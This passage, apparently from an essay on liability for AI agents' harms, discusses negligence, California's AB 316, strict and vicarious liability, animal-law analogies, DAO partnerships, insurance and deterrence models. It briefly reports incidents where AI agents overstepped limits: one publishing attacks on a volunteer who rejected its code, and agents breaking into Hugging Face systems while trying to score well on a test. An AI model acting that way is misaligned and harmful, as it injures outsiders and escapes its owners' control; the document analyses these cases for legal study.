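Someone harmed by an agent often has no contract with the agent's owner and has to rely on tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. The most general tort is negligence. The victim must show that the owner had a duty to take care, did not take reasonable care, and so caused the damage. Negligence requires fault, but an owner who did not supervise the agent can still be liable, because failing to supervise it may be the fault.

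In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for a chatbot's answer that nobody at the airline had reviewed. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. It rejected what it took to be an argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

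MJ Rathbun's operator would be harder to hold liable. If their account is true, they told the agent to answer people without asking first and didn't read what it published. Scott Shambaugh could argue that a reasonable person would have checked. He would also have to prove the rest of a defamation claim, including that the agent published something false and damaging about him.

Causation can be a further obstacle. *Acting with AI* (2026) contrasts a model that drafts an email for its user, where the chain of events is short and easy to see, with an agent, which can produce a long, branching chain that is partly hidden. The victim has to show what a careful owner would have done and that it would have prevented the harm, but the owner or a vendor may hold the only logs. Courts are also reluctant to award negligence damages to people who lost money without suffering injury or property damage,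 which matters for agents whose main power is to spend money.

### What California's AB 316 rules out

In California, an owner who is sued cannot use the defence that the agent acted on its own. AB 316 (section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code) bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from asserting as a defence that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". This wording covers ordinary owners as well as companies. The statute took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

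The statute allows other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. Defendants can also present evidence that someone else was partly at fault, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation. An analysis for the California Legislature (2025) records that senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify these points.

Suppose a property manager in Sacramento uses an agent to handle repairs, and it cancels a plumber's urgent visit. A leaking pipe then floods the flat below. Under AB 316, the manager can't defend herself by saying that the agent made the decision alone. But she can argue that the flat would have flooded before the plumber arrived, that she had no reason to expect such a cancellation, that the plumber ignored a second message asking him to come, or that she supervised the agent with reasonable care. AB 316 doesn't create a new claim, so the neighbour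 still has to prove negligence or some other legal ground.

AB 316 forbids an owner from arguing in her defence that the agent acted by itself, but it allows her to argue that she could not have foreseen what the agent would do, and that defence may succeed. The two arguments can look much alike, because the agent's autonomy is a large part of why she couldn't foresee its actions. Courts can limit the foreseeability defence by asking whether she could have foreseen the general kind of harm, rather than the exact sequence of events. The manager may never have imagined this particular cancellation, but she could surely have foreseen that an agent in charge of repairs might mishandle a repair.

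### When reasonable care leaves a risk behind

Negligence can fail the neighbour even if all the facts are clear. American courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a person is negligent for omitting a precaution if:

> Cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose the manager's agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a flood that does $20,000 of damage. For $150 a year, she could have someone check urgent cancellations, which would halve the chance to 1%. That would prevent an average of $200 in damage a year, so she would be negligent not to do it. A second check, also $150 a year, would halve the chance again to 0.5%, but that would prevent an average of only $100 in damage a year, so she can reasonably leave it out.

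A 1% chance of a flood remains, and if one happens, the neighbour bears the $20,000 loss because the manager has done everything that negligence law required. This gap in liability is wider when the owner can't understand the agent's work well enough to check it, because the only useful precaution may then be not to run the agent.

### Crimes that require intent

Criminal law is usually harder to apply to the owner of an unsupervised agent, because many serious offences require intent or knowledge. The main American hacking statute, for example, punishes someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. In the hypothetical case from Arbel and colleagues, the FBI calls the use of the defence contractor's network a felony, but the householder had only agreed to a faster connection. Prosecutors would struggle to show that the householder intended to enter anyone's network,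 and they can't charge the software.

In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This is a problem mainly where no human intended the act. A burglar who trains a monkey to steal is still a thief, and an owner who tells an agent to break into a network is in a similar position. Some offences require only recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it. An owner who learns that an agent has been breaking into systems and leaves it running might be guilty of one of those.

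### Paying for another's wrong

Vicarious liability makes one person pay for a wrong that another committed. If a delivery driver on his round carelessly hits a cyclist, his employer pays, even if it chose and trained him well. The employer need not be at fault, but it must have had the right to control how he did the work. The employer need not have used that right, so a company can't escape liability by never checking on its drivers.

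This rule is hard to apply to software, because the employer answers for the driver's negligence, and an AI agent can't be negligent when it has no legal duties. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), propose judging software by objective standards of behaviour and holding the people who design and use it responsible. A court could compare the property manager's agent with a competent human assistant. If the assistant would have phoned before cancelling an urgent repair and the agent didn't, the manager would have to pay for the damage, however carefully she had supervised the agent. She would then pay for many of the floods that the neighbour has to pay for under negligence law.

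*A Legal Framework for AI Agents* also favours starting from the law on human agents and letting it develop case by case, because nobody can anticipate every complication. One complication is who has the right of control. Ines can tell her agent what to buy, but only the company behind the app can change how it ranks sellers, so a court might find that the company has more of the relevant control.

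A homeowner who hires a roofer as an independent contractor usually isn't liable for the roofer's carelessness, because she pays for a finished roof and doesn't control the method. An AI agent's owner could similarly argue that he asked for a result and left the method to the software. If courts accepted that argument, owners could reduce their liability by giving up control. It would be better for courts to consider the control an owner could have kept when setting up the agent.

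Employers are liable only for what employees do within the scope of their job. A driver who abandons his delivery round to rob a bank is acting for himself, so his employer isn't liable. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test that OpenAI had given them, which looks more like an employee cheating to meet a target. But whether an act falls within the scope of the job depends partly on whom the employee meant to serve, and there may be no reliable evidence of that for an agent.

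### Strict liability and the keeper of an animal

Strict liability requires neither fault by the owner nor a wrong by anyone else. American courts impose it on activities such as blasting, which most people don't do and which remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Using an agent to buy groceries is unlikely to qualify, because the activity is becoming common and the harm it threatens is mostly financial. The case for strict liability is stronger against someone who releases an agent to probe other people's computers for weaknesses, though a court would still have to extend a rule designed for physical danger.

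Under a broader rule in French law, whoever has custody of a thing is liable for the damage it causes, without proof of fault. In the *Franck* case of 1941, a thief driving a stolen car killed a postman, and France's highest civil court held that the car's owner was not liable because he had lost its "use, direction and control". The rule would cover AI agents only if courts accepted that software is a thing. An owner locked out of a hijacked agent could then argue, as Franck did, that they had lost control of it, but an owner who merely stopped paying attention probably could not.

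The law on dangerous animals is a closer comparison, because an animal also acts on its own. In the English case of *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a trained elephant, which knocked over a booth and injured a performer inside. The judge accepted that this elephant was about as dangerous as a cow. The circus was liable anyway, because elephants are a dangerous species.

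Under the traditional rule, the keeper of an animal from a tame species is strictly liable only after learning that it is dangerous. Applied to agents, this rule would protect an owner from strict liability the first time an agent does harm, but not after a warning. MJ Rathbun's operator left the agent running for six days after it attacked Shambaugh. If it had attacked somebody else in that time, the operator would have been like the keeper of a dog that had already bitten. Some legislatures no longer require a warning. In California, for example, a dog's owner is liable for the first bite.

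Under England's Animals Act 1971, a person who loses or gives up an animal remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one. Under a similar rule for agents, the student who lost the login to her trading agent would still be liable for what it did, even though she could no longer control it.

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have built a "canine agentic framework" on this comparison. It draws on medieval English law, which treated owned dogs differently from foxes and wolves (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*). The framework sorts AI systems by how dangerous and how "domesticated" they are. Weinstock gives an example of each type in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026).

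| Type | Danger | Domesticated | Weinstock's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | Air Canada's chatbot |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | Military AI with a clear owner |
| Fox | Low | No | The agent that attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code |
| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties a stranger's crypto wallet |

Someone bitten by a Pomeranian can sue its owner, unlike someone bitten by a wolf. Weinstock adds a third case, the stray dog, which he compares to an agent whose owner set it a task long ago and forgot about it. He also considers an agent with access to money much more dangerous than one without.

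The framework's weakness is that "domesticated" covers both whether a system has an accountable owner and whether it responds to that owner's control. Often only one of these is true. Weinstock describes the agent in the Shambaugh case as uncontrollable and without an owner, but its anonymous operator could apparently have shut it down at any time, so it looks more like a dog without a collar. Farrar presents the attack on Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, but those agents were closer to pit bulls that had got out of the yard, because OpenAI had built them, was running them and eventually stopped them.

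Animal law handles such cases better than the four labels do. A court doesn't treat a dog as wild because it slipped its lead, and the owner usually can't avoid a claim by pointing out that the dog had stopped obeying.

### Token holders as partners

An investment fund owned by 4,000 token holders is a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, a group that pools money and makes decisions through tokens and software, often without registering a company. Its members may still be sued. In California, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are a general partnership, even if they never meant to form one. Each partner is personally liable for the partnership's debts, even if they were not at fault and did not supervise anything.

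In 2021, a hacker tricked a developer at bZx, a cryptocurrency lending and trading service, into opening an infected file, and then stole about $55 million. Customers who lost about $1.7 million sued bZx's DAO, its founders and several investors for negligence. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), a federal judge in San Diego allowed the main claim to continue, ruling that the customers had plausibly alleged a partnership that included holders of the governance tokens. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that any holder had to pay.

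The bZx DAO later became the Ooki DAO, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sued it for running an illegal trading platform. The DAO had no office where the CFTC could deliver the papers, so the agency sent them through the website's help chat and posted them in the online forum. Several outside groups filed briefs arguing that this was not proper delivery and that the CFTC could not sue the DAO. In December 2022, a federal judge in San Francisco rejected both arguments and held that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association. The DAO never appeared in court, and in June 2023 the judge entered a default judgment with a penalty of $643,542 and a permanent trading ban. The CFTC's allegations never went to trial, and the penalty was against the DAO, not individual holders.

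In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), an investor who had lost money on Lido's tokens sued the DAO, claiming it had sold them illegally, and sued four investment firms as partners in the DAO. Another federal judge in San Francisco, also ruling before any trial, refused to dismiss the claims against Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly because the investor had plausibly alleged that they took part in running Lido. The judge dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures because the complaint didn't show that the firm had done enough to count as a partner.

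The cases suggest different tests for who is a partner or member. In bZx, alleging that defendants held tokens with voting rights was enough to keep them in the case. In Lido, the judge looked for some part in running the business. The CFTC had argued in the Ooki matter that holders became members by voting their tokens. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, calling this an arbitrary way to decide who was liable.

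For the fund with 4,000 holders, the choice of test would determine who is liable. If its agent caused outsiders to lose $2 million, each partner would be liable for the whole amount, not just an equal share of $500. The outsiders could try to collect all of it from one wealthy holder, who would then have to seek repayment from the others. Under the CFTC's test, the holders of the 3% of tokens that took part in recent votes would be exposed, but those who ignored the fund altogether would not. Registering the fund as an ordinary company would normally protect all the holders.

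### Is it fair to make the owner pay?

Several of these rules make people pay for harm they could not have predicted or prevented. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that this is unjust. In his view, people can be responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes how it behaves, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

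In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish raises a different concern, that blame falls on the wrong person. She argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside during a crash. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, public accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, although the systems had given them confusing information and limited their control. Ines is in a similar position because every order carries her name, not that of the company that decided how the agent chooses products.

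Defenders of owner liability reply that somebody has to bear the loss. If the property manager doesn't pay for the flood, the neighbour does, and he neither chose to use the agent nor gained anything from it. The manager ran it for her own benefit and exposed him to the risk. An American appeals court reasoned similarly in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968). A drunken sailor returning to his ship at night opened valves on the dry dock that held it, and the dock partly sank. Nobody told him to do it, and the government gained nothing from it. The court held the government liable because damage by sailors coming and going was a characteristic risk of keeping a ship and crew there.

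This is a good answer to Matthias on compensation, because an owner can pay for damage without accepting blame for it. A company that insures its drivers doesn't admit fault for their future accidents. The neighbour can be paid even if it is still unclear whether anyone deserves blame.

The argument from benefit and risk is a weaker answer to Elish. Ines gets some convenience from her agent, but the company behind the app also profits, and it made most of the choices that created the risk. If benefit and risk are reasons for Ines to pay, they are also reasons for the company to pay, perhaps more. The argument also fails for someone whose identity was stolen to register an agent, because that person created no risk and received no benefit. Tomas, who sold his login for €300, has less of an excuse, but that small payment hardly makes him the main beneficiary of 200 fraudulent agents.

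Under each of the rules below, an owner can be liable without having supervised the agent. The rules differ in whether they require fault and in what connects the owner to the agent.

| Rule | Does the owner have to be at fault? | Does the owner need a right of control? | What else matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution of contracts (UETA, UNCITRAL) | No | No, though control can help to identify the user | The person used the agent to make contracts |
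| Regulation E exception | No | No | The consumer gave access and had not yet told the bank to stop accepting the transfers |
| Negligence | Yes, and failing to supervise can be enough | Not as such, but there must have been a reasonable precaution to take | The carelessness caused foreseeable harm |
| Vicarious liability | No | Yes, whether or not the owner used it | The agent did something that would be a wrong if a human employee did it on the job |
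| Strict liability for dangerous activities | No | No | The activity is unusual and stays highly dangerous despite reasonable care |
| French custody rule | No | Yes, in the sense of use, direction and control | A thing in the owner's custody caused the damage |
| Keeping an animal | No | No, and under the English Act a keeper who loses the animal can remain liable | The species is dangerous, or the keeper knew that this animal was (some laws waive this for dogs) |
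| General partnership | No | Usually a share in running the business, but courts differ on how much | The business owes the debt |
| Crimes of intent | Yes, the owner must have intended the act | No | Prosecutors must prove the owner's state of mind |

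## Does liability deter an owner who cannot control the agent?

Making owners pay compensates victims, and it may also change what owners do before anyone gets hurt. An owner who expects to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to supervise it or run it less. But that reason is weak if supervision doesn't work, if the owner has little money to lose, or if nobody is likely to find the owner.

### Care and activity

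An owner's care level is how much they spend on making the agent's operation safer, for instance by paying someone to check its larger purchases. Their activity level is whether, how often and at what scale they run the agent. Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) uses driving to show why the difference matters. Under negligence law, a careful driver doesn't pay for the pedestrians he injures, so he has no reason to consider them when deciding whether to go out, and will drive on a whim. Under strict liability he pays for every accident, so he drives only when the trip is worth more to him than the harm it can be expected to cause.

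A later survey, Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the mathematics. Suppose an owner runs an agent *z* times and gets a total benefit of *b(z)*. Each run costs *x* in care and has a probability *p(x)* of causing harm *h*. Society does best when the owner chooses *x* and *z* to maximise

> b(z) − z(x + p(x)h)

Under strict liability, an owner who can pay in full faces exactly this sum. Under negligence, an owner who spends the required amount on care, *x\**, is not liable for the harm that still happens. The owner therefore ignores the expected harm, *p(x)h*, and considers only *b(z) − zx\**, so the owner runs the agent too often.

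Suppose a business can run up to four copies of a sales agent. The first would earn $2,000 a month, the second $1,400, the third $800 and the fourth $200. Each month, reasonable care costs $300 per copy and still leaves $1,000 per copy in expected harm to other people. Under strict liability the business pays for that harm as well as the care, so each copy costs it $1,300 and it runs two. Under negligence a business that takes reasonable care doesn't pay for the harm, so each copy costs it $300 and it runs three. The third copy adds $500 to the business's monthly profit and $1,000 to the expected harm to other people.

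If supervision can't reduce the risk, no liability rule can make the agent safer by encouraging the owner to supervise it. Strict liability can still deter the owner from running the agent. Negligence liability usually can't, because skipping a useless precaution isn't careless. A court could in principle find that running the agent was itself careless, but Shavell points out that courts mostly judge how people carry out an activity and have difficulty determining how much of it there should be. The lawyer Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for agents whose risks reasonable care cannot eliminate.

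*The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) argues that courts are wrong to reserve strict liability for uncommon activities. That limit would exempt most owners of agents from strict liability. The formula supports Shavell's argument because it does not depend on how many other people run agents. If a million owners each ignore $1,000 of expected harm, the total ignored harm is a thousand times larger than if a thousand owners do.

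### One agent, two owners

Suppose an agent that buys and resells advertising space earns its owner $2,000 a month. Each month it has a 0.3% chance of causing $1 million of harm to other people, so the expected harm is $3,000. Victims can always trace the agent to its owner, who is strictly liable.

An owner with several million dollars would expect to pay $3,000 a month to earn $2,000, so they wouldn't run the agent. This is the right result because the agent does more harm than good.

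Now suppose supervision costing $300 a month would cut the chance of harm to 0.1%. The expected payment falls to $1,000, and the owner makes $2,000 − $300 − $1,000 = $700. The agent is now worth running, and liability gives the owner a reason to supervise it.

An owner with only $100,000 makes a different choice because they can't lose more than they have. Without supervision, they expect to pay 0.3% of $100,000, or $300 a month, and keep $1,700. Supervision would cost $300 and reduce the expected payment by only $200, to $100. This owner therefore runs the agent without supervision, and outsiders bear most of the expected harm. If victims could trace the agent only half the time, the owner would expect to pay $150 and would still not supervise it.

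Improving tracing from 50% to 100% therefore costs this owner another $150 a month but doesn't change their behaviour. Requiring insurance for the full $1 million would change it. If the insurer charges what it expects to pay out, and can see whether the owner supervises the agent, the premium is $3,000 without supervision and $1,000 with it.

| Owner | Expected monthly cost without supervision | Expected monthly cost with supervision, including the $300 | What the owner does |
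|---|---|---|---|
| Several million dollars, always traced | $3,000 | $1,300 | Runs the agent with supervision |
| $100,000, always traced | $300 | $400 | Runs it without supervision |
| $100,000, traced half the time | $150 | $350 | Runs it without supervision |
| $100,000, fully insured, always traced | $3,000 | $1,300 | Runs it with supervision |
| $100,000, fully insured, traced half the time | $1,500 | $800 | Runs it with supervision |

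Tracing becomes much more valuable once there is insurance money to collect. Raising the tracing rate from 50% to 100% then increases the premium for an unsupervised agent by $1,500 instead of $150. If no form of supervision worked, this increase would stop the owner from running the agent, because the owner would pay a premium of $1,500 but not $3,000.

For a rich owner, a court could make up for poor tracing by raising the damages. If victims find the owner half the time, damages of $2 million bring the expected payment back to $3,000. Doubling the damages has no effect on the owner with $100,000.

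The example assumes that owners care only about averages. A cautious person might well pay $300 to reduce the risk of losing everything they own, even though doing so saves only $200 on average. The example also assumes that the owner knows the risk. Someone who thinks the chance of harm is 0.03% will run the agent without supervision however rich they are, because they expect to pay only $300 on average. An owner who doesn't understand what the agent does could easily misjudge the risk by that much.

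### Owners who can't pay

Economists call someone judgment-proof if they can't pay the damages a court would award, because they have too little money or because the court can't reach it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses the term for anyone who can pay only part of the damages. An electricity company with $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the company can lose only its $100 million. In Shavell's model, people with very few assets take no care, and above that level care increases with assets.

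Such owners take more care under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, supervising the agent only makes the owner less likely to have to pay, whereas under negligence it frees them from liability altogether. In the advertising example, supervision becomes worthwhile for the owner at assets of $150,000 under strict liability and $100,000 under negligence, so someone with $120,000 would supervise the agent only under negligence. Because they would then not be liable, they would ignore the remaining $1,000 of expected harm and might run an agent that shouldn't be running.

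The problem is worse for precautions that make accidents smaller rather than rarer, such as a spending cap or a delay before a deletion becomes permanent. Suppose a cap would reduce the possible harm from $1 million to $150,000. That would prevent an average of $2,550 of harm a month, but it would save the owner with $100,000 nothing, because they would lose everything in an accident with or without the cap. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, studied accidents of this kind and found that banning judgment-proof people from the activity could be best.

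A rich owner can also become judgment-proof on purpose. If they put the agent in a company with $5,000 in its account, and a court respects the company's separate existence, the expected payment falls to $15 a month. Taxi owners in New York have long used this method. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), the cab that injured a pedestrian belonged to a company with two cabs and only the minimum insurance, $10,000. The company's owner allegedly controlled ten such companies, but New York's highest court held that the pedestrian had not alleged enough to reach the owner's personal assets. Taxi and livery accidents in the city rose by 41% in the 1990s, though possibly for other reasons, and many of the victims could not collect what courts had awarded them.

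Evidence also suggests that companies reorganize to avoid liability. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins compared American industries with different exposure to hazards such as carcinogens, and estimated that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. In 1990, when it became clear that a new American law would effectively remove the limits on damages for oil spills, shipping companies and owners of oil cargoes began looking for ways to reduce their exposure. Dividing a fleet of ships among companies requires lawyers and paperwork for each company. An owner of agents would face similar costs per company, but a single company with $5,000 could run hundreds of agents.

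Courts can sometimes ignore the company and make its shareholders pay. Shavell lists this among the remedies, along with making a third party liable for the injurer. The second remedy helps if the third party has assets and can control what the injurer does. For many agents, including Ines's, the obvious candidate is the company that built the product.

Liability for users can also put pressure on developers, because users would switch to safer agents, but only if users can tell which agents are safer. Shavell's 1980 article illustrates this with restaurants. Suppose customers know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning, but can't tell which ones are clean. If restaurants aren't liable, one that pays for better hygiene can't charge more for its meals. Similarly, unless Ines can tell that one shopping agent is less likely to misread her instructions, its developer gains little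 by making it better. If developers are liable, the cost of accidents goes into the price of each agent, so Ines doesn't need to know which is safer.

### Insurance

Judgment-proof owners rarely want full insurance. In the advertising example, $900,000 of the $1 million policy would cover losses that the owner could never pay. Only $300 of the $3,000 premium would therefore protect the owner, and the rest would protect other people.

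Compulsory insurance solves this, and many places already require it for cars. Shavell gives the example of a parent deciding whether a teenager may drive. If adding the teenager to the policy raises the premium, the parent may wait a year or two. The premium can affect the parent's decision even though the parent won't be in the car. It could also influence someone who doesn't know how risky an agent is, as long as the insurer knows.

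Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that compulsory insurance makes people more careful when insurers can observe their precautions and link the premium to them. When insurers can't do this, it usually makes people less careful.

Suppose the advertising agent's insurer can't tell whether anyone supervises it. An owner with full cover gains nothing by spending $300 on supervision, so the insurer assumes there is none and charges $3,000. The owner gives up the agent, although it would have been worth $700 a month with supervision. If the agent earned $3,500 instead, the owner would pay the premium and run it without supervision. An uninsured owner with $200,000 would have supervised it, because spending the $300 would have saved them $400. In that case, compulsory insurance would triple the chance of an accident, although the victims would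 at least receive full compensation.

Insurers find it easier to check equipment than behaviour. For an AI agent, they could confirm that a bank applies a daily spending limit or that a credential can't delete data, but they would find it much harder to know whether the owner watches the agent closely.

Full cover is also too expensive for some people who should be allowed to run agents. For a woman who can't leave her home, the benefit of an agent that handles her letters and appointments might far outweigh the harm it is likely to cause. If she lives on a small pension, she may still be unable to pay the premium. For reasons like these, Shavell concludes that the best requirement may be to cover less than the full harm.

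In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general business liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. Some specialist cover is available, however. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy developed by Armilla that pays for certain losses when a business's AI tools don't perform as expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded around the same time, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. The audits could help with the problem of unobserved care, since they give the insurer a reason to charge careful businesses less.

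These products are for businesses, whereas many judgment-proof owners will be individuals running an agent at home. Thousands of agents built on the same model may also fail in the same way on the same day, and an insurer that covers all of them could itself be unable to pay. Car insurers rarely face this danger because drivers mostly make mistakes independently.

### Bonds and a fund for each agent

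An owner could be required to deposit money that victims can claim, instead of buying insurance. This bond leaves the owner's own money at risk, so it doesn't make them less careful the way insurance can. The bond can be useful even if it is smaller than the full harm. In the advertising example, an owner who would lose a $150,000 bond has just enough reason to pay for supervision.

The owner with $100,000 can't post that bond, however, and would have to give up the agent. With supervision, the agent's expected harm is $1,000 a month, which the owner could pay out of the agent's earnings. Shavell makes the same objection to minimum asset requirements, which exclude people who could pay for the expected harm but not the worst case. For this reason, the best minimum in the 2005 model is always below the full harm. An owner could also pay another company to guarantee the bond, but that company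 would want to know how the owner runs the agent, and would have the same trouble finding out as an insurer.

Some legal scholars have looked to Roman law for a way to tie a fund of money to an AI agent. A Roman slaveholder could let an enslaved person run a business with a separate fund called a *peculium*. The fund legally belonged to the slaveholder, and people who sued him over a contract the enslaved person had made could generally recover no more than the fund was worth. Ugo Pagallo discusses a similar "digital peculium" for robots and software in *The Laws of Robots* (2013).

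The Roman fund both guaranteed some payment and limited the slaveholder's liability. For AI agents, the guarantee strengthens deterrence and the limit weakens it. If the owner of the advertising agent puts $20,000 in its fund and owes nothing more, they expect to lose only $60 a month. A limit like this would make a rich owner almost as careless as a poor one. The Roman fund limited liability only for contracts. When an enslaved person committed a wrong, Roman law usually made the slaveholder either pay the damages or hand the person over to the victim.

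A fund that doesn't limit the owner's liability is more promising, mainly because victims can collect from it without finding anyone. Suppose victims can trace an owner with $100,000 only half the time, and $20,000 of that money is in the agent's fund. They always get the $20,000 and have an even chance of getting the other $80,000, so the owner's expected payment rises from $150 to $180. That is still far too little to make supervision worthwhile. But if the owner has died or disappeared, the fund may be the only money available. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could seize an agent's operating capital in such cases, as maritime courts seize ships. A bank or a wallet company would have to hold the fund so that the agent couldn't spend it.

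### The rewards of being hard to find

Arbel and colleagues point out that everyone who makes or uses agents risks liability, even people with no bad intentions, so other things being equal, people will prefer agents that are hard to trace back to them. Agents also make hiding easier. A criminal can confuse an investigation by using several companies or stolen identities, but starting another copy of an agent is vastly cheaper.

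Wealthier owners gain more from making an agent harder to trace, because they have more to lose if they are held liable. Suppose again that supervision is impossible and the agent has a 0.3% chance of causing $1 million of harm. If victims can always trace the agent, a rich owner loses an average of $1,000 a month by running it. If they can trace it only half the time, the same owner expects to make $500 a month. Buying a verified login like the one Tomas sold for €300 could then pay for itself in about a month. For the owner with $100,000, the same reduction in tracing is worth only $150 a month.

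Raising damages can backfire where tracing is poor. Higher damages make owners more careful if they stay visible, but also increase what they would pay to hide. Making agents easy to trace is therefore more valuable for owners who could pay damages than it might appear from the $100,000 example.

### When monitoring costs the owner more

A company that investigates its own agents may find harm that nobody else has noticed, and then have to pay for it. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) found that strict liability can discourage a company from monitoring its employees and from investigating and reporting their misconduct. These measures prevent some wrongdoing, but they also make it more likely that the company will be punished for the rest.

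Suppose a business runs agents that cause ten losses a year of $10,000 each. The victims trace two of them to the business, so it pays $20,000. If it kept and read detailed logs, it would prevent four of the ten losses, but the logs would show that it was responsible for the other six, and it would pay $60,000. The logs would reduce harm to other people by $40,000 and increase what the business owes by the same amount, so it has a good reason not to keep them.

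Anthropic found break-ins during its July review of its test runs and disclosed them. The victims it reached had not noticed the break-ins. A company that cared only about its liability might have decided not to do the review.

Arlen and Kraakman distinguish monitoring from measures that prevent wrongdoing without making it easier to detect, such as tight controls over who can pay out money. Strict liability usually works well to encourage these preventive measures, because the company knows better than a court which ones are worth the cost. A spending cap on an agent, or a credential that can't delete data, is a preventive measure for its owner. A complete log of the agent's actions is monitoring, and strict liability may discourage it.

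They propose combining strict liability with a duty to monitor. Companies face high penalties, but those that monitor, investigate and report pay less. Even a company that does everything required pays the harm divided by the chance of detection. In the example, a business without logs is caught one time in five, so it would pay $50,000 for each of the two losses that victims trace, or $100,000 in total. With logs, every loss is discovered, so it would pay $10,000 for each of the six, or $60,000, which gives it a reason to keep the logs. A court would have to estimate the chance of detection, which may be difficult for agents. The largest penalties also wouldn't deter a judgment-proof owner.

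Hamdani and Klement argue that penalties severe enough to destroy a professional firm, like those that followed the conviction of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, may discourage such a firm from monitoring its own people.

Rules that depend on what the owner knew can also reward owners for not checking on their agents. If owners become strictly liable only after learning that an agent is dangerous, as keepers of tame animals do, then an owner who reads the agent's messages every week may become strictly liable, while one who never opens the app does not. An inattentive owner like MJ Rathbun's operator would have been safer under such a rule than someone who read every post and missed a warning sign. A court can reduce this advantage by treating owners as if they knew what a reasonable check would have shown them.

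Liability may also give owners some reason to keep logs. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, but They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* reports the firm Gamma Law's view that courts will consider safeguards such as approval requirements, audit logs and monitoring when they decide who is responsible. If so, an owner could use logs to show reasonable care. That would help under negligence, but not under strict liability, where care is no defence.

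### Evidence from bars, guns and cars

Dram-shop laws make a bar liable if it serves a drunk customer who then injures someone. They provide some of the best evidence on what happens when people must pay for harm that someone else directly causes. Rammohan, Hahn and colleagues reviewed eleven studies of these laws in 2011 for the American *Guide to Community Preventive Services*. The median result was a 6.4% reduction in deaths from alcohol-related crashes, with estimates from 3.7% to 11.3%.

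Most such studies compare states with and without the laws, and those states may differ in other ways. Alexander Wagenaar and Harold Holder (1991) instead followed Texas over time. Victims there filed two major, widely publicized lawsuits against bars in 1983 and 1984. Single-vehicle crashes at night often involve alcohol, and those that caused injuries fell by 6.5% after the first suit and by a further 5.3% after the second.

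A bartender can see that a customer is drunk and stop serving them. A bar also has a licence to lose and often has insurance. The results are therefore more relevant to an owner who can watch and stop an agent than to one who can't. They are good evidence that liability makes people use the control they already have.

Gun storage laws are closer to the case of an owner who is absent when the harm happens. Many American states can punish adults who leave a gun where a child can get it. Cummings, Grossman and colleagues (1997) studied the first twelve states with such laws and found that accidental shooting deaths of children under 15 were 23% lower than expected. Daniel Webster and Marc Starnes (2000) repeated the analysis with more states and more years. They found a fall of about 51% in Florida but no clear effect in the other states combined. Florida's law was the first and allowed felony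 charges. The difference suggests that a law may do little if owners haven't heard of it or don't think the penalty is serious.

These gun storage laws mostly threaten criminal punishment, which can deter people who have no money to lose. For that reason, Shavell lists criminal liability as a remedy for judgment-proof injurers, though he notes that punishment such as prison is expensive for society. The precaution is also unusually simple, because a gun in a locked cabinet can't be fired. Most owners of AI agents have no equally reliable way to make an agent safe while still using it.

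Car insurance offers a test of whether compulsory cover makes people careless. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) compared American states between 1970 and 1998, when many introduced compulsory insurance. They found that the laws reduced the number of uninsured drivers, but that wider insurance led to more road deaths. Laws that reduced drivers' liability for accidents also increased deaths. Both results fit Shavell's model for insurers that can't observe care, since insurers can't easily tell how someone drives from day to day.

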